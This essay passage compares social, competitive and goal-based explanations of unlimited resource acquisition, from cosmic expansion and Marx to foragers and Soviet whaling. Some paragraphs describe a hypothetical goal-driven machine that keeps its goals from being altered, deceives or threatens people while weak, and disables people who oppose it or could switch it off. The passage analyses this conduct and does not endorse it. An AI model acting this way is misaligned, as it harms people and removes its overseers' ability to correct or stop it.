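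The expansion thesis is consistent with what astronomers see if civilisations expand quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation could take over the cosmos discreetly with only slightly more effort, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilisations that harvest whole galaxies but not against machines that spread inconspicuously. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that a civilisation might stay quiet because it wants to compute as much as possible. It may do best to wait until the universe is colder, when it could carry out up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. Quiet expansion is hard to test, because a sky full of quiet machines looks much like a sky with none. The 2026 paper proposes searching for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology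 as well as for galaxies with missing starlight.

### Expansion as a duty

An agent may also expand because it thinks it ought to. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the thought that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" while nobody uses their energy. Horkheimer and Adorno had complained that Bacon's utopia had come true on a "telluric scale", and Bostrom counts it a loss that it has got no further. His unit is the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he takes to contain 10¹³ stars. If engineers could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, then the supercluster could support

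10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time, or about that many lives in a century. Readers who distrust simulated people can count biological ones. With ten billion around each star, every second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. He estimates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it reduced the risk of humanity never settling space by one percentage point.

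The duty depends on several views about value, including that good lives add up, so that a trillion are far better than a billion, and that goods in the far future count for nearly as much as goods today. Bostrom also considers the position of the many philosophers who deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anyone. If only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, settlement is valuable mainly because some of them might live long enough to enjoy it. Speed then matters again and has to be weighed against safety.

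Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions, but such a civilisation might choose not to. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space enthusiasts have ignored how closely space is tied to war. For example, anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. He expects people in distant settlements to become strangers or enemies over time, and he advises against settling space for the foreseeable future. Torres, influenced by Deudney, concludes in Nautilus that colonising space could make human extinction more likely, because colonies would diverge through evolution and have no common government to keep the peace.

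*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It accepts that strategists should take the risk of vast suffering seriously but warns that such arguments could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. On Bostrom's numbers, a delay matters little. If Deudney and Torres are even slightly right about the danger, the benefits of waiting a few thousand years would far outweigh the loss. That reasoning does not extend to preventing settlement permanently, where the two sides disagree on the factual question of whether settling many worlds would protect humanity from disaster or create more ways to cause one.

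### Claims in space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has 113 parties, forbids states from appropriating celestial bodies. It also lets them keep ownership of whatever they build there, so a state might own every machine on an asteroid without owning the asteroid. The Stimson Center notes that the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let private firms extract resources, though these appear inconsistent with the treaty's language. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, thinks the treaty and other legal precedent would probably also apply to missions to other stars, where distance would limit any claim to rule. Barentine (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, looks for remedies beyond the treaty that would also serve states' own interests.

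Recent proposals are mostly about timing. *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could turn a brief technical lead into permanent superiority by taking unowned resources within the solar system, without using violence. It suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement. The rough figures in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* show why a brief lead might be enough. If somebody spent $500 million starting a swarm, a rival who noticed four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up. Some readers of that post replied that growth on Earth could decide the contest before anyone went to space.

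In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space proposes enforcing property rights in other star systems. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that this would make permanent the distribution of wealth that existed before advanced AI, with some people buying up other people's galaxies and a permanent underclass rich only by 2026 standards.

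Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the same supplement. It describes a scheme in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent enforcer, more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. Punishment would be useless across intergalactic distances, since news of a crime in Andromeda takes more than two million years to arrive. The enforcer would instead prevent colonists from seizing what belongs to others, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. Forethought admits that a bad rulebook might last forever, that one bug could affect every colony at once, and that the surveillance would be extensive. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its few rules.

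Those conditions are hard to meet, and the result would be odd, since people would place an unbeatable power in every settled part of the cosmos to keep anyone from grabbing it. Armstrong and Sandberg had foreseen a similar outcome with a less friendly motive. A ruling group that feared escape might send "police probes" to most of the universe even if it had no use for anything there, and so control an enormous region while acquiring hardly anything from it.

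### A universe with one agent

Selection for expansion requires colonists who differ and make their own decisions, so it would not operate if there were only one agent with no rivals. The moral case for expansion doesn't depend on rivals, but it would motivate only an agent that cared about the lives at stake. An agent that wanted only to compute decimals of pi could fully understand *Astronomical Waste* and see no reason to act on it.

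Expansion would still be useful, though this would justify less of it than Bostrom suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg list five motives for expansion. Some groups want to colonise, others want to escape, and the dominant group wants to stop them. A civilisation may also want to take the universe before others do, or to insure itself against catastrophe. Only insurance would clearly apply to a lone agent with no factions, and a few thousand distant outposts would provide most of it. The defences Bostrom describes would have little to guard against except natural disasters and strangers the agent had not yet met. His better reason for expansion is computing power, because an agent with an open-ended goal can keep using more of it.

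A lone agent would also have little reason to hurry. Sandberg shows that on a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year for a speed improvement of one part in a billion. Bostrom notes that a singleton would have no arms race to drive its research. Its main reason to hurry would be the expansion of the universe, which slowly carries galaxies out of reach.

Expansion could also create rivals for an agent that has none. A probe that settles Andromeda has to act for millions of years without instructions, and its copies have to copy themselves correctly each time. If their goals drift, they will control a galaxy's resources and have a reason to race the agent for the next galaxy. To expand, the agent would have to trust its copies completely or value the extra computing enough to accept that risk.

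## Social form or consequence of having goals

Horkheimer and Adorno's idea of domination has several parts, and the machines Omohundro and Bostrom describe fit only some of them. For example, a machine that took over an uninhabited galaxy for its computing power would acquire vast resources, but it would not obviously dominate anything. An argument that explains why machines acquire resources may therefore explain only part of what worried Horkheimer and Adorno.

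### Acquisition compared with domination

The domination of nature and the drive to acquire resources are most alike in treating things as interchangeable. Horkheimer and Adorno complained that a laboratory can use any rabbit and that prices make a marsh comparable with a wagon. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would treat the whole world this way. It could use iron from a bridge as well as iron from an asteroid, and the bridge itself would matter only for predicting what would happen once the iron was gone.

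Command over other people fits the convergent drive toward resource acquisition less well. Hegel's lord needs a living bondsman who can understand and obey orders. A machine that can do its own work has no use for a bondsman, and other people's wills matter to it only when they get in its way. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that this will happen often, because for almost any very specific objective, somebody is likely to act against it. The agent may then have reason to take away that person's power to act. This would be disabling people rather than commanding them, as when an engineer floods a valley for a reservoir and displaces the villagers. A machine too weak to manage alone would have to hire, deceive or threaten people, so it might command them until it had robots. People could be worse off once it stopped needing them, since a lord has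 a reason to keep his bondsmen alive.

The repression of inner nature has no obvious counterpart in the machine. A machine that prevents its own goals from changing comes closest, because it binds its later self much as Odysseus does when he has his men tie him to the mast. But Odysseus still wants to go to the Sirens and has arranged to be stopped, whereas a machine with a single goal has no second desire to repress.

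The two accounts also differ on what control is for. Omohundro's machine would give up control once it stopped helping, whereas the people Horkheimer and Adorno described had come to value it for its own sake. But if the machine has an open-ended goal, such as computing digits of pi, control may never stop helping, and an outside observer could not tell the machine from a tyrant. A designer could, because giving the machine a different goal would change what it does, while a tyrant would find a new excuse for control. Horkheimer might answer that reason did not set the machine's goal either, and he would be right, because the machine has only what he called subjective reason, which finds means to ends it does not judge.

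The social explanations are mostly about people like Odysseus. A goal-based argument could be completely right about machines and still not explain why he has servants or why he ties himself up.

### Money and rule as causes

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compares two ways of using money. A peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. He has gone from a commodity to money to another commodity, and once he has his clothes he is finished. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. He has gone from money to a commodity and back to money, which would be pointless unless he ended with more than he started with. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where

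M′ = M + ΔM

and ΔM is the gain. Nothing about £110 tells the merchant to stop. It is a limited sum, just as £100 was, and he has the same inducement to increase it. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits".

He credits the underlying distinction to Aristotle, who held that an art pursues its end without limit, but that the end limits the means. A doctor wants her patient to be as healthy as possible, but she does not want to give him as much medicine as possible. Household management needs only so much wealth because it treats wealth as a means, while money-making treats wealth as the end, so no amount is enough. This is close to the distinction between goals that an agent can meet and open-ended goals, and it traces the lack of a limit to the end an agent pursues.

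This is a difficulty for Horkheimer and Adorno because the peasant may calculate as carefully as the merchant. Instrumental reason therefore describes both men and cannot explain why only the merchant has no stopping point. Walsh (2024) argues more broadly in *Alienation and Autonomy* that the critique of instrumental reason led Horkheimer, Adorno and Habermas to misunderstand the logic of capitalism, and that critical theory should abandon that critique. Marx's example of the two traders supports Walsh on the narrower question of why accumulation never ends.

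Marx adds competition as a second cause. In a later chapter of *Capital Volume One*, he writes that it compels a capitalist to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it, even if he would like to stop. He considers a miser's passion for wealth a personal quirk, but the same passion in a capitalist the effect of a "social mechanism". Marx did not think every society contained this mechanism. He grants that very different kinds of society produce more from year to year, and gives the example of Indian peasants who worked their own land and owned their tools. Their output could grow without anyone accumulating capital.

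Marx's capitalist resembles Odysseus more than the machine does. He commands other people, since accumulating capital means exploiting more of them, and he denies himself, because he regards his own consumption as a robbery of his capital. Marx quotes Dr Aikin's 1795 account of Manchester manufacturers. Early in the eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to remark on it. By the end of the century the manufacturers lived expensively, and Marx thought some display of wealth had become a business necessity because it helped a man get credit. If so, the owners' self-repression belonged to one phase of capitalism and faded within a few generations, while their workers went on abstaining because they had no choice.

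Murray Bookchin's *What Is Social Ecology?* (1993) argues that the domination of nature began before capitalism. Leiss had described mastery of nature as power between people, and Bookchin adds a history of how that power developed. In his account, early human groups divided tasks by age and sex without anyone ruling. Elders were the first to secure privileges, followed by men, warriors and chiefs, and later by classes and states. Only people accustomed to command could conceive of commanding nature. Bookchin sees the change in magic, where early hunters pleaded with the spirit of the game and later ones tried to coerce it. Markets eventually added the rule he calls "grow or die", under which a firm that stops expanding loses to its rivals, even if its owner cares about forests. He doubts that technology was the cause, because people cleared the forests of England for iron forges with axes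 that had hardly changed since the Bronze Age.

Bookchin admits that he is speculating about the earliest societies, and the order of events he proposes is hard to check. The idea of dominating nature is also distinct from the practice. Most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas disappeared in the millennia after people first arrived, though researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. If hunting caused even part of this loss, then people who probably had no kings and no notion of ruling nature did lasting damage to it while trying to feed themselves.

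### Whether the machine is capitalism in disguise

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) offers a social explanation of the fear of machines. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang remarks that technology start-ups already behave this way, since they try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He concludes that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence, they imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism". He believes their fear is sincere, but thinks it reflects their own inability to see moderation as a virtue and is not evidence of a real threat.

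Chiang says the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He says corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Insight in this sense is close to what Horkheimer called objective reason. Chiang assumes that a really intelligent machine would have insight, but Bostrom denies this in his orthogonality thesis.

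The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within a month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which accepts the resemblance and explains it. Evolution optimises for reproduction, markets for money and politics for winning elections. A corporation and a superintelligent machine would both be optimisers of this kind, and both could know what people value without acting on it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander adds that the resemblance can't show that superintelligent machines will never exist, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants can't show that engineers will never build a fusion power plant.

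Alexander also shows how easy it is to accuse people of projection. With Chiang's method, one could argue that Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because he was a superstar who drew money towards physics departments. Chiang's history is also wrong. The theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago, and Silicon Valley took it up later.

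Alexander is right that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. But his post gives little reason to believe in the danger, as several commenters complained. He might have answered Chiang's remark that a superintelligence could just as well be a mathematician who spends all its time proving abstract theorems. The convergence thesis addresses this case, because a mathematician with no other interests would still have a use for more computers. Other readers defended Chiang as writing only about capitalism, but he does write that the fears need not reflect a real threat. Chiang later made a more defensible claim, one compatible with thinking the machines dangerous. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will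 use it.

Chiang's charge would be stronger if it began with economics, where Omohundro got his model of a rational agent. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had already accused economists of treating a feature of market societies as the human condition. In *The Original Affluent Society*, he says that markets make everyone's means insufficient, that economists turned this insufficiency into an axiom, and that scholars then pictured the Stone Age hunter with "bourgeois impulses and paleolithic tools". By the same reasoning, Omohundro attributed bourgeois impulses to a chess computer.

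This objection applies to the examples but does not undermine expected utility theory, which requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent and can describe a monk as well as a merchant. "As many games as possible" and "as many paperclips as possible" have the form of Marx's M′, and people who grew up among sales targets may find that form more natural than it is. Bookchin had made a similar complaint about ecology in *Nature and Ideology*, where he objected to people who describe nature as a kind of corporation or computer and then reduce an ecosystem to the energy moving through it.

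*AI Sprints* (2025) also applies critical theory to AI, but its concern is what scholars may lose when they rely on language models for research. Drawing on Horkheimer and Adorno, it warns that such research favours knowledge that people can quantify and formalise, and it connects this with the way reason's promises of freedom turn into new means of domination. The warning continues Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint about nature without qualities, and it would apply even if no machine ever tried to acquire anything.

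### What each explanation predicts

Applying the three explanations to the same agents is a better way to investigate what causes acquisition than arguing about who is projecting onto whom, which will not show the cause. The social explanation attributes limitless acquisition to particular institutions, such as capital or hierarchy. The competitive explanation attributes it to rivals, and the goal-based explanation attributes it to the usefulness of more resources for the agent's goals.

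| Agent | Social explanation | Competitive explanation | Goal-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers without rulers or markets | They accumulate little, even where they easily could | They accumulate if neighbours threaten them | They accumulate whatever is worth keeping |
| A capitalist firm | It expands as long as it is a capitalist firm | It relaxes once it has no rivals | It expands while expansion serves its owners' aims |
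| Soviet planners | They stop (Marx) or carry on (Bookchin) | They expand in step with foreign threats | They expand whatever their targets measure |
| A lone machine with an open-ended goal | It has only the drives its makers' society gave it | It stops | It continues while the gains exceed what it gives up |

### Foragers

Sahlins called foragers the original affluent society. People can become affluent by producing much or by desiring little, and he thought foragers had done the second. He noted that they tend to eat all their food at once, as though more would always turn up. If he was right, whole peoples with goals and intelligence have seen no point in acquiring more resources.

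Sahlins's best evidence came from Richard Lee, who recorded the activities of one camp of !Kung foragers in the Kalahari Desert for four weeks in 1964. Adults spent about 20 hours a week getting food. Kaplan collects the later corrections in *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”*. When Lee added toolmaking and housework, the figures rose to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. Lee's four weeks of records also missed the leanest months of the year. Nancy Howell, a demographer who lived with the !Kung for two years, found them very thin and often hungry, and about half of their children died. Sahlins also used a study from Arnhem Land in Australia, where researchers had persuaded nine adults at a mission station to live on wild food. By the fifth day, several of the men were threatening to leave and buy flour and rice.

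Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) have since analysed better data on working time in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*. They used 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, recorded when researchers visited at random moments of the day. Men who did no commercial work put in about 45 hours a week, and men whose work was wholly commercial about 55. Women worked close to 55 hours either way. The Efe of central Africa, the only people in the sample who lived mainly by foraging, worked the second least in a wider comparison of 22 populations, including 14 industrialised countries. Sahlins was therefore partly right about men and markets but wrong about women. Bhui told MIT Sloan that even the least commercial people generally worked harder than Sahlins had claimed. Bhui and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show that markets caused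 the extra hours.

Working hours are a poor measure of wants. Sahlins mostly inferred that hunters wanted little from the fact that they worked little, and Kaplan lists other reasons for resting. In the Kalahari, the G/wi spend the middle of the day in the shade because the heat could kill them, and the !Kung stop hunting when there is nothing worth hunting. The anthropologist Jon Altman asked why foragers who can now get rifles, motor vehicles and CD players seem to want them without limit. This is hard to explain if their wants were as modest as Sahlins thought.

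This suits the goal-based explanation fairly well. People who move camp several times a year have to carry whatever they own, so a second cooking pot may be more trouble than it is worth. Sahlins recognized this in a passage that Fifth Estate's *The Original Affluent Society* reprints, where he calls restraint in wealth both an imperative of the foraging life and a creative adaptation to it. This fits the exception Bostrom made for agents without advanced technology.

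Social customs can also stop people from accumulating goods. Salali and Migliano (2015), in *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, studied the Mbendjele BaYaka of northern Congo and their farming neighbours. Foragers of this kind store no food, and their customs even out wealth. A hunter who tries to save meat for later can expect his relatives to eat it. Salali and Migliano argue that preferring a small reward now to a larger one later is sensible in such a society and prevents wealth and hierarchy from building up. They expect more patience where people can store food. If they are right, institutions affect both what people gain by acquiring things and how much they care about the future, which is usually taken as given in the argument that AI systems will seek resources.

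The forager evidence therefore counts against the claim that all human beings always accumulate, but it does not show that foragers lacked a reason to. Competition explains little here, since foragers also have neighbours and seldom respond to them by building up stocks.

### A firm and a five-year plan

"Grow or die" is too strong even for capitalist firms, the case Marx and Bookchin had in mind. The Keiunkan, a hot-spring inn in Japan, traces its founding to the year 705 and still has fewer than forty rooms. Many barbers work for decades in a single shop. Owners like these live on what they earn, and rivals do not always drive them out. Large companies also stop expanding when they run out of profitable investments, and return the money to their shareholders.

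Marx can accommodate the second observation because his claim is about capital, not any one company. The shareholders put their money into something else, where it keeps growing. The innkeeper is harder for him to explain. He could say that she owns an inn but does not act as a capitalist, since she wants her inn and her guests as well as money. That seems true, but it suggests that an owner's aims explain growth better than the market does, since an owner with mixed aims may stop expanding even in a capitalist economy. An owner who wants only profit has no reason to stop, even with no rivals left.

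The Soviet Union abolished private capital and most markets, so its record is a fair test of whether these cause the domination of nature. Soviet leaders pursued mastery of nature more enthusiastically than most capitalists. Between 1931 and 1933, prisoners dug a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic, largely by hand, and it proved too shallow for most seagoing ships. From the 1960s, planners diverted so much water from the Aral Sea's two feeder rivers, mainly to grow cotton, that the sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, eventually lost most of its water. The planners knew the sea would shrink and had calculated that the cotton was worth more than the fish.

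The Soviet Union's environmental record counts heavily against the hope that people will stop dominating nature once they have abolished capital. One can defend this hope by calling the Soviet Union state capitalist, but then "capitalism" includes an economy without investors or stock markets. Bookchin's view fits the Soviet case much better. He had written that the end of class rule would not guarantee the end of hierarchy, and Soviet society was extremely hierarchical.

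Rivalry between states explains some of the Soviet drive to acquire resources. In 1931 Stalin said that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced ones and had to catch up in ten years or they would crush it. Steel and canals might have helped it catch up, but whaling could not. Over about 25 years, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere but reported only 2,710. The country had little use for the meat, and crews threw much of it away. Planners judged the fleets by gross output, raised the targets after a good year and paid bonuses for exceeding them.

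Soviet whaling shows that an open-ended goal can operate without capital and almost without competition. An office in Moscow had set a target, and the crews' pay depended on it, so nobody involved needed to want dead whales or even mastery over the sea. This closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, except that people could still end the whaling, and the fleets did eventually stop. The Soviet leadership also dropped a larger scheme, a plan to turn northern rivers southwards, in 1986 after years of protest from scientists and writers. By then, Soviet institutions had become slightly more responsive to people who stood to lose from their plans.

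### A machine without a society

No one has observed a lone machine with an open-ended goal, so claims about how one would behave rest on calculations and theorems. The competitive explanation implies that such a machine would stop acquiring resources once its last rival was gone. That seems wrong because, as Bostrom argued, the machine could still use more computing power.

Chiang would ask how such a machine came to have such a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly questions stories of convergence, which tend to picture a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Living things balance many values, and language models adapt to their context so readily that their answers, when compared, may seem to express inconsistent values. The paper predicts that a superintelligence would keep this plurality because it lets intelligence cope with an unpredictable world. That is possible,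 but usefulness is a weak guarantee that plurality will survive. An intelligence with many values may do better over a long evolution, but a narrow one could do a lot of harm before it failed. Even the Soviet whalers, who were ordinary people with many values, did a lot of harm because they were given a badly chosen target.

If somebody does build the lone machine, the social explanation may account for how it got its goal, perhaps because a company wanted strawberries to sell, without explaining what the machine does afterwards. A company seeks profit only as long as enough judges, clerks and shareholders treat it as a company. The machine stores its goal in its own memory, and if it can prevent people from altering that memory, it can keep pursuing the goal without anyone's cooperation. Its drive to acquire resources would have a contingent origin, but from then on it would follow from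 the goal whatever happened to the society that made the machine, even if that society reformed capitalism.

### A mixed answer

No single explanation gets all four cases right, but two of them can be combined. Having a goal gives an agent a reason to get whatever serves it. Institutions or designers then decide whether the goal has a limit and whose losses count. In a simple form, an agent takes one more unit of a resource if

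*g* > *c* + *λL*

where *g* is what the unit adds to the agent's goal, *c* is what the agent has to give up to get it, *L* is the loss to everyone else and *λ* is the weight the agent gives to that loss. Say that draining another marsh would bring a farmer ten sacks of grain for work worth four, and that the fishermen who use the marsh would lose the equivalent of twenty. She drains it if 10 > 4 + 20*λ*, that is, if *λ* is below 0.3.

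The cases differ in the gain from taking more (*g*), the burden of taking it (*c*), and the weight given to the people it harms (*λ*). A forager has a high *c* because he must carry what he owns, and his relatives' claims on his meat keep *g* low. For Marx's merchant, *g* does not fall as he gets richer, since the next £10 is as welcome as the last. Rivals raise *g* because they will take whatever he leaves and use it against him. The planners who emptied the Aral Sea gave the fishermen a *λ* close to zero, and the protests of 1986 raised *λ* a little for other people. A machine whose only goal is strawberries has a *λ* of zero, and its *g* stays above zero while there is land left.

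Such an answer can easily become empty, because the inequality will fit any conduct if one picks the values after seeing what an agent did. It has content only when one can establish the terms beforehand, for example from a company's charter, a rule about bonuses or a custom of sharing. It would then be wrong if agents kept accumulating, at considerable trouble to themselves, after they had clearly met their goals and had no rivals or dangers to fear. Some very rich people look like counterexamples, though most of them have rivals, and it is hard to say what their goals are.

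The answer also overstates designers' freedom. A company whose machine counts everybody's losses may earn less than one whose machine ignores them. Bookchin described this trap for the entrepreneur with a conscience, and Hanson's models of colonisation suggest that the frontier eventually goes to whoever ignores such losses. Competition would then influence *λ* itself. A binding agreement among the designers could prevent this, so the pressure is contingent in principle, though the agreement may be hard to reach.

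Designers may also fail to give a machine the goal they choose. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* separates outer alignment, specifying the right objective, from inner alignment, getting the machine to learn that objective. Soviet planners had the first problem with whaling, because they wanted a productive industry but specified gross output. They also had the second, because managers across the Soviet economy learned to hide how much their factories could produce to keep the next year's target from rising.

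*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* proposes that designers could also leave the machine uncertain about its objective. It conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will disempower others in all or almost all cases, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. A machine that is unsure whether strawberries matter more than villages has a reason not to destroy the villages. But the exception may be large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten nearly every objective it might turn out to have. The conjecture therefore seems to need a machine that is also uncertain whether it ought to be running.

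Horkheimer and Adorno could accept most of this and still object that it concerns only acquisition. Habermas was probably right that people who live by labour cannot give up technical control, and the inequality explains when such control spreads beyond what they need. But the inequality has no term for a landlord who enjoys being obeyed and would keep his tenants even if a machine could farm the land better, or for a man who treats his own happiness as a danger. Adding the landlord's pleasure to *g* would record that he has it, but not explain how he came to have it. That explanation requires a history of people living under the rule of others, of the kind that Marx and Bookchin tried to write.
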